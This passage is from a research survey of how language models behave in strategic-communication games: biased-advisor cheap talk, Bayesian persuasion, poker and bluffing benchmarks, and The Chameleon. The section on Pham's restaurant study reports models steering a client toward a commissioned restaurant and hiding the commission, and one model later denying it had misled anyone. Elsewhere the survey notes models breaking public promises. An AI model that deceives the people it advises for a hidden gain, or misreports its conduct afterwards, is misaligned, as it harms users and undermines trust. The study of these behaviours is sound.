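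Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 did so in 20 to 64 per cent. The four models without extended reasoning never named one. The reasoning models answered 41 of 45 questions correctly in a separate quiz about the players' ideal actions, so they mostly understood the game, but they didn't use the intervals without the hint.

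Naming the right interval doesn't prove that a model derived it, because the formula is standard and was probably in the training data. In another test, the prompt overstated the number of intervals by two, giving a number that no equilibrium at that bias can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and named a true equilibrium interval in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages, while no other model did so in more than 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 mostly used the false number, sending labels such as "Interval 9". With the correct hint, it may have been computing the boundaries or just producing intervals for whatever number it received.

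The first analysis of the hint test gave the opposite result. The decoder took the first number in each message and put all of these numbers on one scale, which worked while the messages were plain numbers. With the hint, one batch could contain both "Interval 7", which the decoder read as 7, and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", which it read as 0.51. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact boundaries in 80 per cent of its messages, but the decoder's output showed a sender distinguishing only two intervals, with a score of 0.170. After Hasani Balyani and colleagues built a decoder that handled each kind of message separately, the score rose to 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529. They also compared the text of the messages directly with the correct intervals, without a fitted program, and this check is the strongest evidence that the reasoning models could produce those intervals.

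A different decoder failed on the plain numbers. It converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and embeddings do not preserve the value of a string such as "0.0592". As a result, senders who revealed nearly everything appeared to be almost babbling. In both cases, the messages contained information that the receiver's program could not extract.

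The larger doubt is whether the models had anything to gain from being vague. The decoder learns from the sender's own messages, so it corrects any regular exaggeration. At b = 0.12, the sender's average loss against this decoder is 0.0144 with full revelation and 0.0496 with the equilibrium, because the receiver has to guess within each interval. Giving a model the hint raised its own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The equilibrium is a good strategy against a receiver who expects it and responds to it, but the experiment had no such receiver. The models did not know this, as the prompt mentioned only a receiver who would choose an action. Still, the experiment cannot show whether they would be vague when doing so would reduce their loss.

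### A recommendation with a hidden commission

In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) set up a cheap-talk game in which models often chose to deceive. One model plays Maya, a Honolulu blogger who advises tourists on where to eat, and another plays Alex, a tourist looking for authentic Hawaiian food. Maya knows that one restaurant, Luau, is authentic, and that the other, Coco, is overpriced and partly non-Hawaiian but pays her a 20 per cent commission. Alex knows none of this. They talk, Maya recommends one of the two, and Alex chooses.

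In the baseline version, Pham instructed Maya to balance her business needs against her reputation and her client's satisfaction. In the other version, Pham instructed her to put commissions first and to lie or manipulate if Alex seemed doubtful. Pham also varied whether the players could see earlier consultations and how far Alex trusted Maya. The senders were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, each facing a receiver from a different model family.

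When told to deceive, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded nearly every time. Without that instruction, three of the four models recommended Coco in most trials when Alex trusted Maya fully and the two had a shared history. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 85 per cent of them. With less trust, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 recommended Coco in at most half of the trials, but Alex followed 95 to 100 per cent of those recommendations.

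| | Hasani Balyani and colleagues | Pham |
|---|---|---|
| What the sender wants | An action slightly above the truth | A booking at Coco, or a satisfied client |
| How the prompt puts it | A payoff formula | A commission to weigh against reputation |
| Message | One short message, usually a number | A conversation ending in a recommendation |
| Receiver | A program fitted to the messages | Another language model |
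| Outcome measured | Information the decoder can recover | Recommendations and bookings of Coco |

The conflict of interest is sharper in the restaurant game than in Crawford and Sobel's model, where a biased advisor still wants the action to rise with the state. Maya's commission gives her a reason to favour Coco however bad its food is. Only her concern for her reputation counts against doing so, and the prompt leaves the weight of that concern up to her. Pham writes the payoffs in the same quadratic form as Crawford and Sobel, but the models saw only the verbal description, which doesn't match the formula. Luau is 1 and Coco is 0 in Pham's notation, so a positive bias would push Maya towards Luau.

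The story may also have encouraged deception, because the model was playing Maya, whom critics had accused of recommending only restaurants that sponsor her. Pham asked the model to plan its strategy before the call and again before each reply, so it had many chances to work out how to steer Alex. A sender limited to one short message has less room to hide a commission or answer an objection.

Alex also had little basis for resisting Maya's suggestions. His prompt said that he expected to book a restaurant she suggested, and he had no other source of information. In the version with partial trust, Maya's prompt said that Alex knew something of her mixed reputation, but Alex's printed instructions are the same as in the version with full trust. The experiment therefore shows more about how Maya responds to a client described to her as wary than about how a wary client responds to her.

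A sender can also recommend Coco without lying, since it does serve some Hawaiian dishes, but a sender who doesn't mention the commission is withholding information. Pham's count of scheming in the baseline version includes both these omissions and false statements. Asking the models afterwards did little to clarify this. In the version that told Maya to deceive, Claude 3.7 Sonnet always denied trying to mislead Alex, while GPT-4o always admitted it.

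These conversations also can't show how informative Maya's recommendations were, because Coco is always the worse match for Alex. A decoder fitted to them would soon learn to choose Luau whatever Maya says. To compare the two findings properly, an experimenter would have to vary which restaurant is authentic, keep the commission and the prompt fixed, and have both a live model and a fitted decoder respond to the same recommendations.

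### Committing to a rule in advance

A sender without credibility may gain by limiting what it can later say. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, studied a sender who chooses a rule for what to reveal before learning the facts, shows the rule to the receiver, and cannot then distort or hide the outcome. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, and the judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor designs an investigation that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 if he is innocent. After a report of guilt, the judge puts the probability at exactly 0.5. If she convicts when indifferent, she convicts 60 per cent of defendants, though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty.

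The seller who earns a commission on any sale can also gain from commitment. The good is sound with probability 0.4, and the buyer buys only if it believes that probability is at least 0.5, so cheap talk alone produces no sales. Suppose the seller can commit to saying "sound" whenever the good is sound and two-thirds of the time when it is not. The buyer then hears "sound" with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.8, and after hearing it believes the good is sound with probability 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The buyer is now indifferent, and if it buys, the probability of a sale rises from 0 to 0.8, compared with 0.4 if the seller had committed to complete honesty.

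No rule can do better. The buyer's belief may go up or down, but averaged over all the messages it must equal the original 0.4. If the buyer purchases with probability s and needs a belief of at least 0.5 each time, then 0.5 × s cannot exceed 0.4, so s is at most 0.8. The buyer earns nothing on average from this arrangement, just as if it had walked away. (Should the indifferent buyer refuse, the seller can lie slightly less often and make almost as many sales.)

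Without commitment, the seller would go back to describing every good as sound. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as in any other communication game with the same preferences, so no other way of communicating would get this seller more than 0.8.

Commitment sometimes favours honesty over half-truths. In Crawford and Sobel's quadratic game, the sender's average loss is b² plus the receiver's average squared error, so a sender who could commit would choose complete honesty. This also explains why revealing the state worked so well in the benchmark, where the decoder learns whatever rule a model follows and responds to it correctly, much as if the model had committed to that rule. Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose cheap talk as their model because real advisors speak after seeing the facts and can't bind themselves to a rule that outsiders can verify.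 But their fitted receiver gives the sender some of the credibility that such advisors lack.

### Whether a language model can commit

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows one way to bring commitment into games between language models. Models play both sender and receiver, for instance the writer of a recommendation letter and the HR officer who decides whether to accept the student. The method puts the sender's commitment into words and chooses each side's strategy by searching for better prompts. The receiver's prompt includes the sender's rule, so the experimenter vouches for that rule.

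*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) drops that guarantee, since a persuader in an ordinary conversation can't write the listener's prompt. Instead, the persuading model explains during the conversation how its message depends on the facts. A seller's agent might say that it describes all of its sound goods as sound, and some of its defective ones too. This tells the listener how to interpret the message, but the explanation is itself cheap talk, because an agent that describes all its goods as sound has good reason to give the same explanation.

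*Information Bargaining* (2025) examines where the sender's advantage comes from, using 87 persuasion settings, including 62 that theorists have already solved. Of five models, only o3 and DeepSeek R1 gave answers close enough to the theory to qualify for the main experiments. With these two, long-term persuasion turned out much like long-term bargaining, which supports the idea that the sender's advantage comes partly from making the first proposal as well as from knowing more. The selection limits how far this result applies to language models in general, because three of the five models did not qualify and the two that did were likely to agree with published theory again.

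A commitment is real only if the receiver knows the rule and has grounds to believe that the sender will keep it. A model's promise is weak grounds, since *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. Publishing the model's instructions would help only if the model followed them reliably. To follow a rule such as lying two-thirds of the time, the model would also have to randomise in the right proportion.

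The agent's operator could make the commitment for it. A short program could receive the facts, draw a random number, and send "sound" or "not sound" according to the announced rule. The rule is credible if the buyer can inspect the program and be sure that it is the one in use. But the program would then determine the message, and anything the model added in its own words would still be cheap talk.

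A buyer might also rely on a record of past sales, and Kamenica and Gentzkow mention reputation as an informal kind of commitment, but a record takes time to build. Suppose a seller's agent claims to call two-thirds of bad goods sound but really calls all of them sound. If the claim were true, the chance of eight bad goods in a row all being called sound would be (⅔)⁸, or about 4 per cent. With 60 per cent of goods bad, a buyer would need roughly 13 purchases to encounter eight bad ones, so the record does little to deter a seller who expects to deal with each buyer only once.

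Partial commitment can be enough if the receiver can check the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome stays the same when the sender may conceal a test result, as long as the receiver knows which test the sender chose and can verify anything the sender discloses. For example, a buyer who knows that the seller had the good inspected but receives no certificate can infer that the result was unfavorable.

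## Bluffing when a claim can be challenged or costs money

A seller who earns a commission on any sale will describe every product as sound, so a buyer who knows about the commission ignores the description. Suppose the seller can also offer a warranty that costs nothing to honour on a sound product but costs 2 on an unsound one. If the commission is 1, a seller who offers the warranty on an unsound product loses 1 overall. Only sound products then come with a warranty, so the buyer can rely on it as a sign that the product is sound.

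Economists call an action like this a costly signal. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) sets out when such a signal works. In his model, employers can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. The degree separates able applicants from the rest if it costs them less and the higher wage it brings is worth the cost only to them.

With the warranty, a false claim always costs more than it earns. In poker, and in party games where players challenge each other's claims, a false claim brings a penalty only if an opponent challenges it, and a mistaken challenge brings a penalty for the challenger. Some false claims therefore remain in equilibrium, and in simple games we can calculate how many.

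### How often a poker player should bluff

Two poker players are in the last round of betting, with P chips already in the pot. The bettor knows whether its hand will win, but the caller doesn't. The bettor can either check, which means betting nothing and letting the better hand take the pot, or bet B chips. If it bets, the caller must either fold, giving up the pot, or call by also putting in B chips, and then the better hand takes the whole pot.

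Let x be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins P + B against a bluff and loses B against a strong hand, so the caller is indifferent between calling and folding when

x(P + B) = (1 − x)B, which gives x = B ÷ (P + 2B).

A bluff wins P if the caller folds and loses B if the caller calls. If the caller calls with probability y, bluffing is worth no more and no less than giving up when

(1 − y)P = yB, which gives y = P ÷ (P + B).

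For P = B = 1, a third of bets are bluffs and the caller calls half the time. If the bettor bluffed more often, the caller would call every bet and the bluffs would lose money. If the bettor bluffed less often, the caller would always fold, and the bettor would want to bluff with every losing hand.

Suppose the bettor holds the winning hand half the time. A bettor that never bluffs gets no calls, so its winning hands earn only the 1 chip already in the pot, as they would by checking, and it averages 0.5 chips per hand. A bettor that bluffs with every losing hand always gets called, so it wins 2 chips with half its hands, loses 1 with the other half, and also averages 0.5. But if it bets all its winning hands and half its losing ones, it averages 0.75 whether the caller calls or folds.

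In equilibrium, bluffs earn nothing on average. The extra 0.25 comes from the strong hands, which now win 2 chips half the time because the caller can't safely fold to every bet. The result of a single bluff, win or lose, therefore doesn't show whether the strategy behind it is good.

The bet still conveys information. It raises the caller's belief that the bettor has the winning hand from 1/2 to 2/3, while a check lowers it to 0. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, describe randomisation in such games as a way of controlling how much an action reveals. The share of bets that should be bluffs rises with the size of the bet, from a quarter at half the pot to two-fifths at twice the pot, because the caller has to risk more to see the bettor's hand.

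A player doesn't always need to randomize to bluff at the right rate. With many different losing hands, it could bluff with the same half of them every time, and the caller, who can't see the cards, would face the same odds as if the player had chosen at random. The caller can exploit a fixed habit when the hands the player bets are too strong or too weak as a group.

### A game with a price on false claims

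Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had language models play a game called Strategic Claim. In each of ten rounds, two players receive private whole numbers from 1 to 6, all equally likely. Each player claims a number at least as high as its own and, at the same time, sets a threshold. It challenges the opponent if the opponent's claim reaches that threshold, and a threshold of 7 means that it never challenges. The payoffs for a round add up as follows:

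- The higher claim earns 3. If the claims are equal, each player earns 1.
- If a player challenges a false claim, the challenger gains 4 and the claimant loses 4.
- If a player challenges a true claim, the challenger loses 2 and the claimant gains 2.

Without challenges, both players would claim 6 every time, and their claims would reveal nothing. Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed an exact equilibrium of the game with challenges. In that equilibrium, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4 with equal probability, and a player with a 3 or higher tells the truth.

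One third of these claims are false. A player holds a 1 and claims 6 with probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, and holds a 6 and claims it with probability 1/6, so the false share of claims of 6 is 1/12 ÷ (1/12 + 1/6) = 1/3. The same calculation applies to claims of 5, and to claims of 3 and 4, where the false claims come from players with a 2. Challenging any of these claims earns 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 on average, so the opponent is willing to challenge some and leave others unchallenged.

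The opponent sets its threshold at 4, 5 or 6 with probability 3/16 each and at 7 with probability 7/16. Each claim from 3 to 6 comes up a quarter of the time, which is enough to calculate what each one earns:

| Claim | Chance of a challenge | Earned by comparing claims | Total if the claim is false | Total if the claim is true |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3/16 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.375 |
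| 5 | 6/16 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 9/16 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 3.625 |

Each step up in the claim gains a bluffer another 0.75 from the comparison and loses another 4 × 3/16 = 0.75 to challenges, so all four claims are equally good for a bluffer. An honest player with a high number does much better, because a challenge takes 4 from a bluffer and gives an honest player 2. As in Spence's model, the player who can back up the high claim loses less by making it.

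A bluffer's payoff doesn't depend on whether it holds a 1 or a 2, so players with a 1 and players with a 2 could swap bluffs and the result would still be an equilibrium. With or without the swap, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and players with a 3 never do. A third of all claims are false, but the share is two-thirds among players with a 3 or lower.

### How the models bluffed

In February 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran 400 of these games among seven models, five of which produced enough usable answers to analyse. With a private number of 3 or less, GPT-4o-mini bluffed at a rate of 0.109, Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.291, DeepSeek V3 at 0.630, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.711 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.732. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies often broke off early, and the software had to recover its moves from its reasoning.

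Three of these rates are close to the equilibrium's two-thirds, but the bluffs came from the wrong numbers. Claude Haiku bluffed 50 per cent of the time with a 1, 82 per cent with a 2 and 88 per cent with a 3, when it should have always bluffed with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3. Against an equilibrium opponent, these mistakes lower its payoff only slightly. Bluffing with a 3 earns 0.25, the same as telling the truth, and honestly claiming a 1 earns 0, while bluffing would earn 0.25. The mistakes would matter more against an opponent who noticed that too many of Haiku's claims were false and challenged more often.

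Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tried to predict moves in games they had held back from the analysis. Each language model's average bluffing rate alone predicted those moves at least as well as any of the game-theoretic models did. The language models therefore differ a lot in how readily they bluff, but these games provide no good evidence that the differences come from reasoning about payoffs.

The wording of the rules can greatly change how often a model bluffs. In ten self-play games per version, Claude Haiku bluffed at a rate of 0.588 under the original rules, 0.589 under a formal description and 0.577 under a bare list of payoffs. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 0.079 under the original rules to 0.674 under the formal description and 0.650 under the list of payoffs. The incentives were the same in all three versions, but only the original rules used the word "bluff", and only the other two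 showed the range of numbers the model could claim in that round. The jump could have happened because GPT-4o-mini avoids what the rules call bluffing, or because it overlooked its options until the prompt listed them.

### How the first release went wrong

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The first release reported that the models' bluffing rate settled within 4 per cent of the equilibrium rate, but two mistakes had combined to produce that result.

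The first mistake was in the data. The experiment limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), and models that reason at length often reached the limit before giving an answer. The software replaced each empty reply with a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5 and recorded this as the model's choice. That happened in 99.5 per cent of Kimi K2's moves and 86 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, so both models seemed almost never to bluff. Their opponents also looked better than they were, because anyone who claims 4 against such a player wins the comparison every round and is never challenged.

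The second mistake was that the first release calculated the equilibrium bluffing rate from payoffs that differed from those in the actual game. This gave a target of 0.340 for players with low numbers, but the correct rate is two-thirds. With the empty replies included, the recorded rate fell to 0.344 in the last two rounds, very near the wrong target. Among real answers, the rate in those rounds was 0.515, after rising and falling over the earlier rounds.

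The wording test also had an error. The analysis program looked for each move in a field that the reworded versions had left blank, so it reported a bluffing rate of zero. The first release concluded that rewording the rules eliminated bluffing, when it had left one model's bluffing unchanged and made the other bluff about eight times as often. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found these errors by rechecking the raw transcripts, and they withdrew the claims that depended on them. Missing answers are easy to mistake for honesty in a bluffing experiment because both look like cautious play in the record.

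### Poker against a near-equilibrium opponent

Researchers have much better reference strategies for poker. A solver is a program that approximates an equilibrium by calculating how often to take each action with each possible hand. In no-limit Texas hold'em, players hold two private cards each and share up to five face-up cards, which the dealer reveals in stages between betting rounds. They may bet any number of their chips. Researchers usually report results in big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the game.

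In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested 14 model configurations in two-player poker against an agent made by their own company, which sells poker training software. Each configuration played 5,000 hands, and a statistical correction removed much of the effect of luck. All 14 lost. GPT-5.3 lost the least, at 16 big blinds per 100 hands, followed by GPT-5.4 at 17.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 20.4, but these differences are too small to rank the three reliably. GPT-4 lost 136.2, more than twice what a player would lose by folding at every opportunity. Provost and colleagues say a strong professional usually wins around 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

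Provost and colleagues also compared the models' opening moves with the agent's. When the opponent had raised, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, never as a bluff, and called with almost everything else. An attentive opponent could therefore recognize what a second raise meant and fold anything but a very strong hand. The models generally varied their actions too little, apparently because they looked for the best move with the hand they held and didn't consider what other hands they might have played the same way.

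The losses in the benchmark may understate this problem, because the company's agent doesn't adapt to its opponent. In the game with P = B = 1, a bettor that never bluffs still averages 0.75 against a caller that keeps calling half its bets. Its average drops to 0.5 only when the caller notices and starts folding. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark detects moves that lose money against equilibrium play but not moves made with the wrong frequency. They call the models "likely highly exploitable", but they inferred this from the patterns of play and did not measure it.

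*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reduces models' losses against the same agent by giving them expert advice. A program identifies the kind of situation the model is in, retrieves the relevant advice from a library written by experienced players, and limits the model to options the advice supports. For example, the advice may be to bet strong hands and some weak ones but usually check middling ones. For the opening round, it includes how often to take each action with each hand.

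| Player | Plain prompt, big blinds per 100 hands | With expert advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |

Slumbot, a conventional poker program that won the last annual computer poker competition, in 2018, lost 19.4 to the same agent. With the advice, all three models lost less than half as much as Slumbot. But people wrote the advice on when to bluff, so the improvement shows how well a model can follow a strategy and is little evidence of whether it could devise one. The results date from May 2026 at the latest, and newer models may well play better than any of these, since GPT-5.3 lost less than an eighth as much as GPT-4, which is less than three years older.

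### Deliberate bluffs and misread cards

Some bets that look like bluffs are accidents. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2 per cent of hands, usually by getting the suits wrong. In an example that Li and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.6 held a four with two more fours among the shared cards, a strong hand, but described it as a king and queen that had missed the shared cards completely. If a model bets after misreading its hand like this, an observer can't tell from the bet alone whether the model meant to represent strength.

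In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) tried to separate deliberate bluffs from accidental ones using the models' private reasoning. Seven models played 50 tournaments of 20 hands at the same table. Singla and colleagues counted a bet or raise as a possible bluff if it came after the first shared cards and the player's estimated chance of winning was below 35 per cent. A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, then read the player's written reasoning and decided whether the player knew its hand was weak.

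The overall bluffing score combines four measures: the share of bluffs that were deliberate (25 per cent), the share that made every opponent fold (40 per cent), how often the shared cards suited a bluff (20 per cent), and how often the player called with weak hands compared with how often it bluffed (15 per cent). Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.83. It made six bluffs, all of which the judge considered deliberate, and four succeeded. Singla and colleagues consider a score reliable only if it is based on at least 20 bluffs, so Grok 4's lead means very little.

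The score also has problems that more data wouldn't solve. Whether a bluff succeeds depends partly on the opponent. Half of all pot-sized bluffs fail against an equilibrium opponent, so a player with a higher success rate may have met opponents who fold too much. The last part of the score goes up when a player bluffs less, which is odd in a measure of bluffing. Singla and colleagues also say that the judge comes from a model family with no player at the table, but one of the seven players, GPT-5.4, is from the judge's family.

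In one of their examples, Grok meant to bluff but actually had the better hand. It held an ace and an eight, and the shared cards were a two, a ten and a three, followed by another two. It wrote that it had nothing and bet twice, reasoning that cautious players give up under repeated pressure. DeepSeek V3.1 folded a king and a jack. Grok's ace was ahead at that point and would probably have won anyway, so checking might have served it as well.

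Players can also learn from each other's habits. Claude Opus 4.6 kept notes between hands, and in one tournament it raised with an ace and a queen because it had noted that Grok, playing under another name, tended to fold to that kind of raise. Grok folded, and Claude went on to finish with the largest gain of any tournament. It's less clear that notes help in general. In a separate test of three models, none performed statistically significantly differently with notes from earlier games than without them, and the paper is inconsistent about which condition had the notes.

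Claude won the most chips over the 50 tournaments but ranked fifth on the average of nine skill scores. With 1,000 hands in all, luck still played a large part, and the results of the four middle-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

### Teaching a model to mix

Wang and colleagues tested whether rules drawn from a solver could help models state the right probability for each action. They argue that writing about poker mostly recommends one best action for a hand, so a model trained on it can discuss bluffing fluently without learning how often to bluff.

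They first trained a decision tree to imitate a commercial solver on more than 250 million decisions. Each branch ends in a single action, and the tree produces a mixture by spreading probability over several branches. To explain how to play a given hand, their method finds another hand that the solver plays differently in the same public situation and describes the relevant difference in words. The language model reads this comparison, without seeing the solver's answer for its own hand, and predicts the probability of each action.

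Each prediction's score was its average error per action. If the solver bets 60 per cent of the time and checks 40 per cent, a model that answers "always bet" is off by 0.4 on both actions, so its score is 0.4. Across eight model configurations, the average error was 0.211 with a plain prompt and 0.100 with the comparison. With the comparison, the models picked the solver's most frequent action 76.1 per cent of the time, up from 57.2 per cent with the plain prompt. Giving them the solver's numerical summaries without an explanation raised the average error to 0.256. Showing them the path through the tree without a second hand gave an average error of 0.173.

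In one case, a player holding a ten and a nine faces a raise when the shared cards are an eight, a six and a five. A seven would complete a straight. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 mostly folded, the cautious choice. The solver never folds here, but sometimes calls and sometimes raises. After reading a comparison with a jack and a four, which the solver does fold, GPT-5.5 moved towards the solver's mix of calls and raises.

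The method is far from teaching a model to bluff on its own. It consults the solver about the hand in question to choose a useful comparison, and a player with access to that solver could follow it directly. The test also covers only single decisions, and a model that correctly states a 60–40 mixture must still choose at random in those proportions when it plays.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Liar's Dice, in which players hide their dice and take turns making higher claims about all the dice until someone challenges. Their version has two players with two three-sided dice each, so the chance that a player has at least one 3 is 5/9. If a player always opens with a bid on 3s when it has one and never does otherwise, the opponent's belief that it has a 3 rises to 1 after the bid. If the player always makes that bid with a 3 and also makes it half the time without one, the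 belief rises only to 5/9 ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 5/7.

The comparisons reduced the models' average error in this game from 0.174 to 0.105, but the path through the tree alone reduced it to 0.116. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second hand helped less than in poker because there are only six possible pairs of dice, so there was often no close comparison available.

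## Informing allies without informing the adversary

A speaker often addresses allies and adversaries at once, unlike in poker, where everyone who sees a bet is an opponent, or Hanabi, where everyone who gets a hint is a partner. For example, two colleagues negotiating with a supplier may want to remind each other of their price limit without letting the supplier work it out. If they can't leave the room and have no private code, they need words that convey more to a colleague than to the supplier.

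### One word for two audiences

The Chameleon, a party game from 2017, is built on this problem. All the players see a category and a list of words that belong to it. Everyone except one player, the chameleon, also learns which word is the secret, but the others do not know who the chameleon is. Each player in turn says one word related to the secret, and the chameleon has to say something too. Then they vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if they choose the wrong player. If they choose the right one, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret in one try.

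Suppose the category is food, the list has 16 words, and the secret word is pizza. Nora, Omar, Pia and Raj speak in that order, and Pia is the chameleon.

If Nora says "pepperoni", Omar and Raj can be sure that she knows the secret. But Pia can also see that only pizza fits. She can say "slice" and sound as well informed as anyone, and if the others vote for her anyway, she names pizza and wins.

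If Nora says "tasty", Pia learns nothing, but Omar and Raj also learn nothing about Nora, because a chameleon could have said the same thing. If everyone talks like this, the vote is a random choice among four players.

If Nora says "cheese", about five words on the list still fit: pizza, lasagna, burger, pasta and sandwich. Suppose a chameleon speaking first would have a 5/16 chance of giving a clue that fits pizza, while a player who knows the secret always gives one. The probability that Nora is the chameleon then falls from 1/4 to about 0.09. Pia now has to take a risk. If she assumes the word is burger and says "bun", she gives herself away. She can then rule out burger, but her final guess among the other four words has only a 1/4 chance of being right. Saying "melted" would be safer, but a clue that adds nothing to the previous one may also look suspicious.

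*GIFT* (2026) trains language models on the related game Who's the Spy, in which the outsider has a word similar to the one the other players share, and no player knows who holds the odd one. If a description is too explicit, the outsider can work out the others' word and adjust its own descriptions to match.

### How often the group can win

Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, analysed the game for N players and K possible words. They assume that the group agrees on a strategy before play, and that the chameleon knows this strategy but not the secret. The real game has no such agreement, but they add one because players without it could be following any strategy. They argue that copies of the same model have something similar to an agreement, since they share the same knowledge and reasoning.

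Write D_w(r) for the probability that a player who knows the secret w gives the clue r. Two kinds of strategy ignore what earlier players have said:

- A concealing strategy gives similar clues whatever the secret is. For every pair of secrets w and v, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ D_w(r) × log[D_w(r) ÷ D_v(r)], is at most a small number α. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.
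- A revealing strategy gives clearly different clues for different secrets. For every pair, the total difference, Σ |D_w(r) − D_v(r)|, is at least α. This total is 0 for identical distributions and 2 if the two secrets have no clue in common.

Against a concealing strategy, the chameleon can pick a word from the list at random and give a clue for it. Its clues then look much like everyone else's, so the vote finds it only about 1/N of the time. The group's chance of winning is at most 1/N plus a term that vanishes as α approaches zero. (The paper divides this extra term by N once more than its proof justifies, so the printed bound is too tight for strategies that conceal imperfectly.)

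The simplest concealing strategy is to say the same thing whatever the secret word is. The group then finds the chameleon with probability 1/N, and the chameleon guesses the word wrong with probability (K − 1)/K, so the group wins with probability (K − 1)/(NK). With N = 4 players and K = 16 words, this is 15/64, or about 23 per cent. The players don't have to coordinate their votes, because random votes also identify the chameleon a quarter of the time.

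With a revealing strategy, each clue adds to the chameleon's evidence. Suppose every clue is three times as likely under the true secret as under another word that seemed equally likely at first. Three clues raise the odds to 27 to 1, and seven raise them to 2,187 to 1. The group's chance of winning therefore falls exponentially towards zero as players join, even if the group always finds the chameleon. The bound on this chance includes a factor of 6(K − 1), where K is the number of words. This factor is 90 for 16 words, so the bound is more informative for large groups than for a game with four players.

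The group can do better by building on earlier clues. Karabag and colleagues propose a strategy in which each clue is a set of candidate words. With four players and 15 words, the first player names 12 words that include the secret, choosing the rest at random. The second names nine of those 12, the third names six of the nine, and the last names three. All the words still in play remain equally likely to the chameleon.

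A player who knows the secret always keeps it in the set, but the chameleon has to guess which three words to drop. It drops the secret with probability 1/5 if it speaks first, 1/4 if second, 1/3 if third and 1/2 if last. If it drops the secret, the other players notice, those still to speak reveal nothing more about the secret, and they all vote for the chameleon. The chameleon then knows that the secret is one of the three words it dropped, so it guesses right a third of the time. If nobody drops the secret, the players vote for the first speaker, because a chameleon who speaks first is the least likely to drop it. If the first speaker is the chameleon, it also has three words to choose from.

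Averaged over the speaking order, the chameleon exposes itself in 32 per cent of games. In another 20 per cent, it speaks first and its clue happens not to rule out the secret word, but it still loses the vote. The group therefore finds the chameleon in 52 per cent of games and wins two-thirds of those, or 35 per cent overall, compared with 23 per cent if its members say nothing useful. With more players, the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1) grows like log N, so the group's chance of winning is of order log(N)/N. If each clue removes l words, Karabag and colleagues show that this chance is at least [(log(N + 1) + 0.4) ÷ N] × [(l − 1) ÷ l].

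Players in an ordinary game can't recite lists, but the clue "cheese" similarly narrows 16 words to about five. Omar could then say "oven", which fits pizza and lasagna but not a burger.

### How the models played

Karabag and colleagues ran 100 four-player games for each combination of models, with 16 words in each category. Three copies of one model formed the group, and either a fourth copy or GPT-5 played the chameleon. The players voted without the usual discussion. In the prompt, the researchers warned them that an obvious word might reveal the secret and a cryptic one might make them look like the chameleon.

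| Group's model | Finds a chameleon of the same model | That chameleon guesses the secret | Group wins | Group wins against GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% | 2% |

The GPT-5 group found the chameleon in 64 per cent of games but never won, because the chameleon always guessed the secret. Karabag and colleagues discarded games in which a model's reasoning ran too long, which left 84 per cent of the GPT-5 games. Even so, with no wins in about 84 games, the group's true win rate is probably below 4 per cent. They ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have helped both the group and the chameleon.

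All the other models also fell well short of 23 per cent. Qwen3 won most often when playing against itself, but mainly because its chameleon guessed poorly. When GPT-5 played the chameleon, Qwen3's win rate dropped from 11 to 2 per cent. Adding players didn't help either. Groups of Llama models won 14 per cent of three-player games and 3 per cent of eight-player games, but would have won 31 and 12 per cent by saying nothing useful.

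The results from The Chameleon are stronger evidence of over-revelation than the experiment with biased advisors, in which a model usually lost more by being vague. In The Chameleon, a clue that every player could have given would have raised the group's chance of winning.

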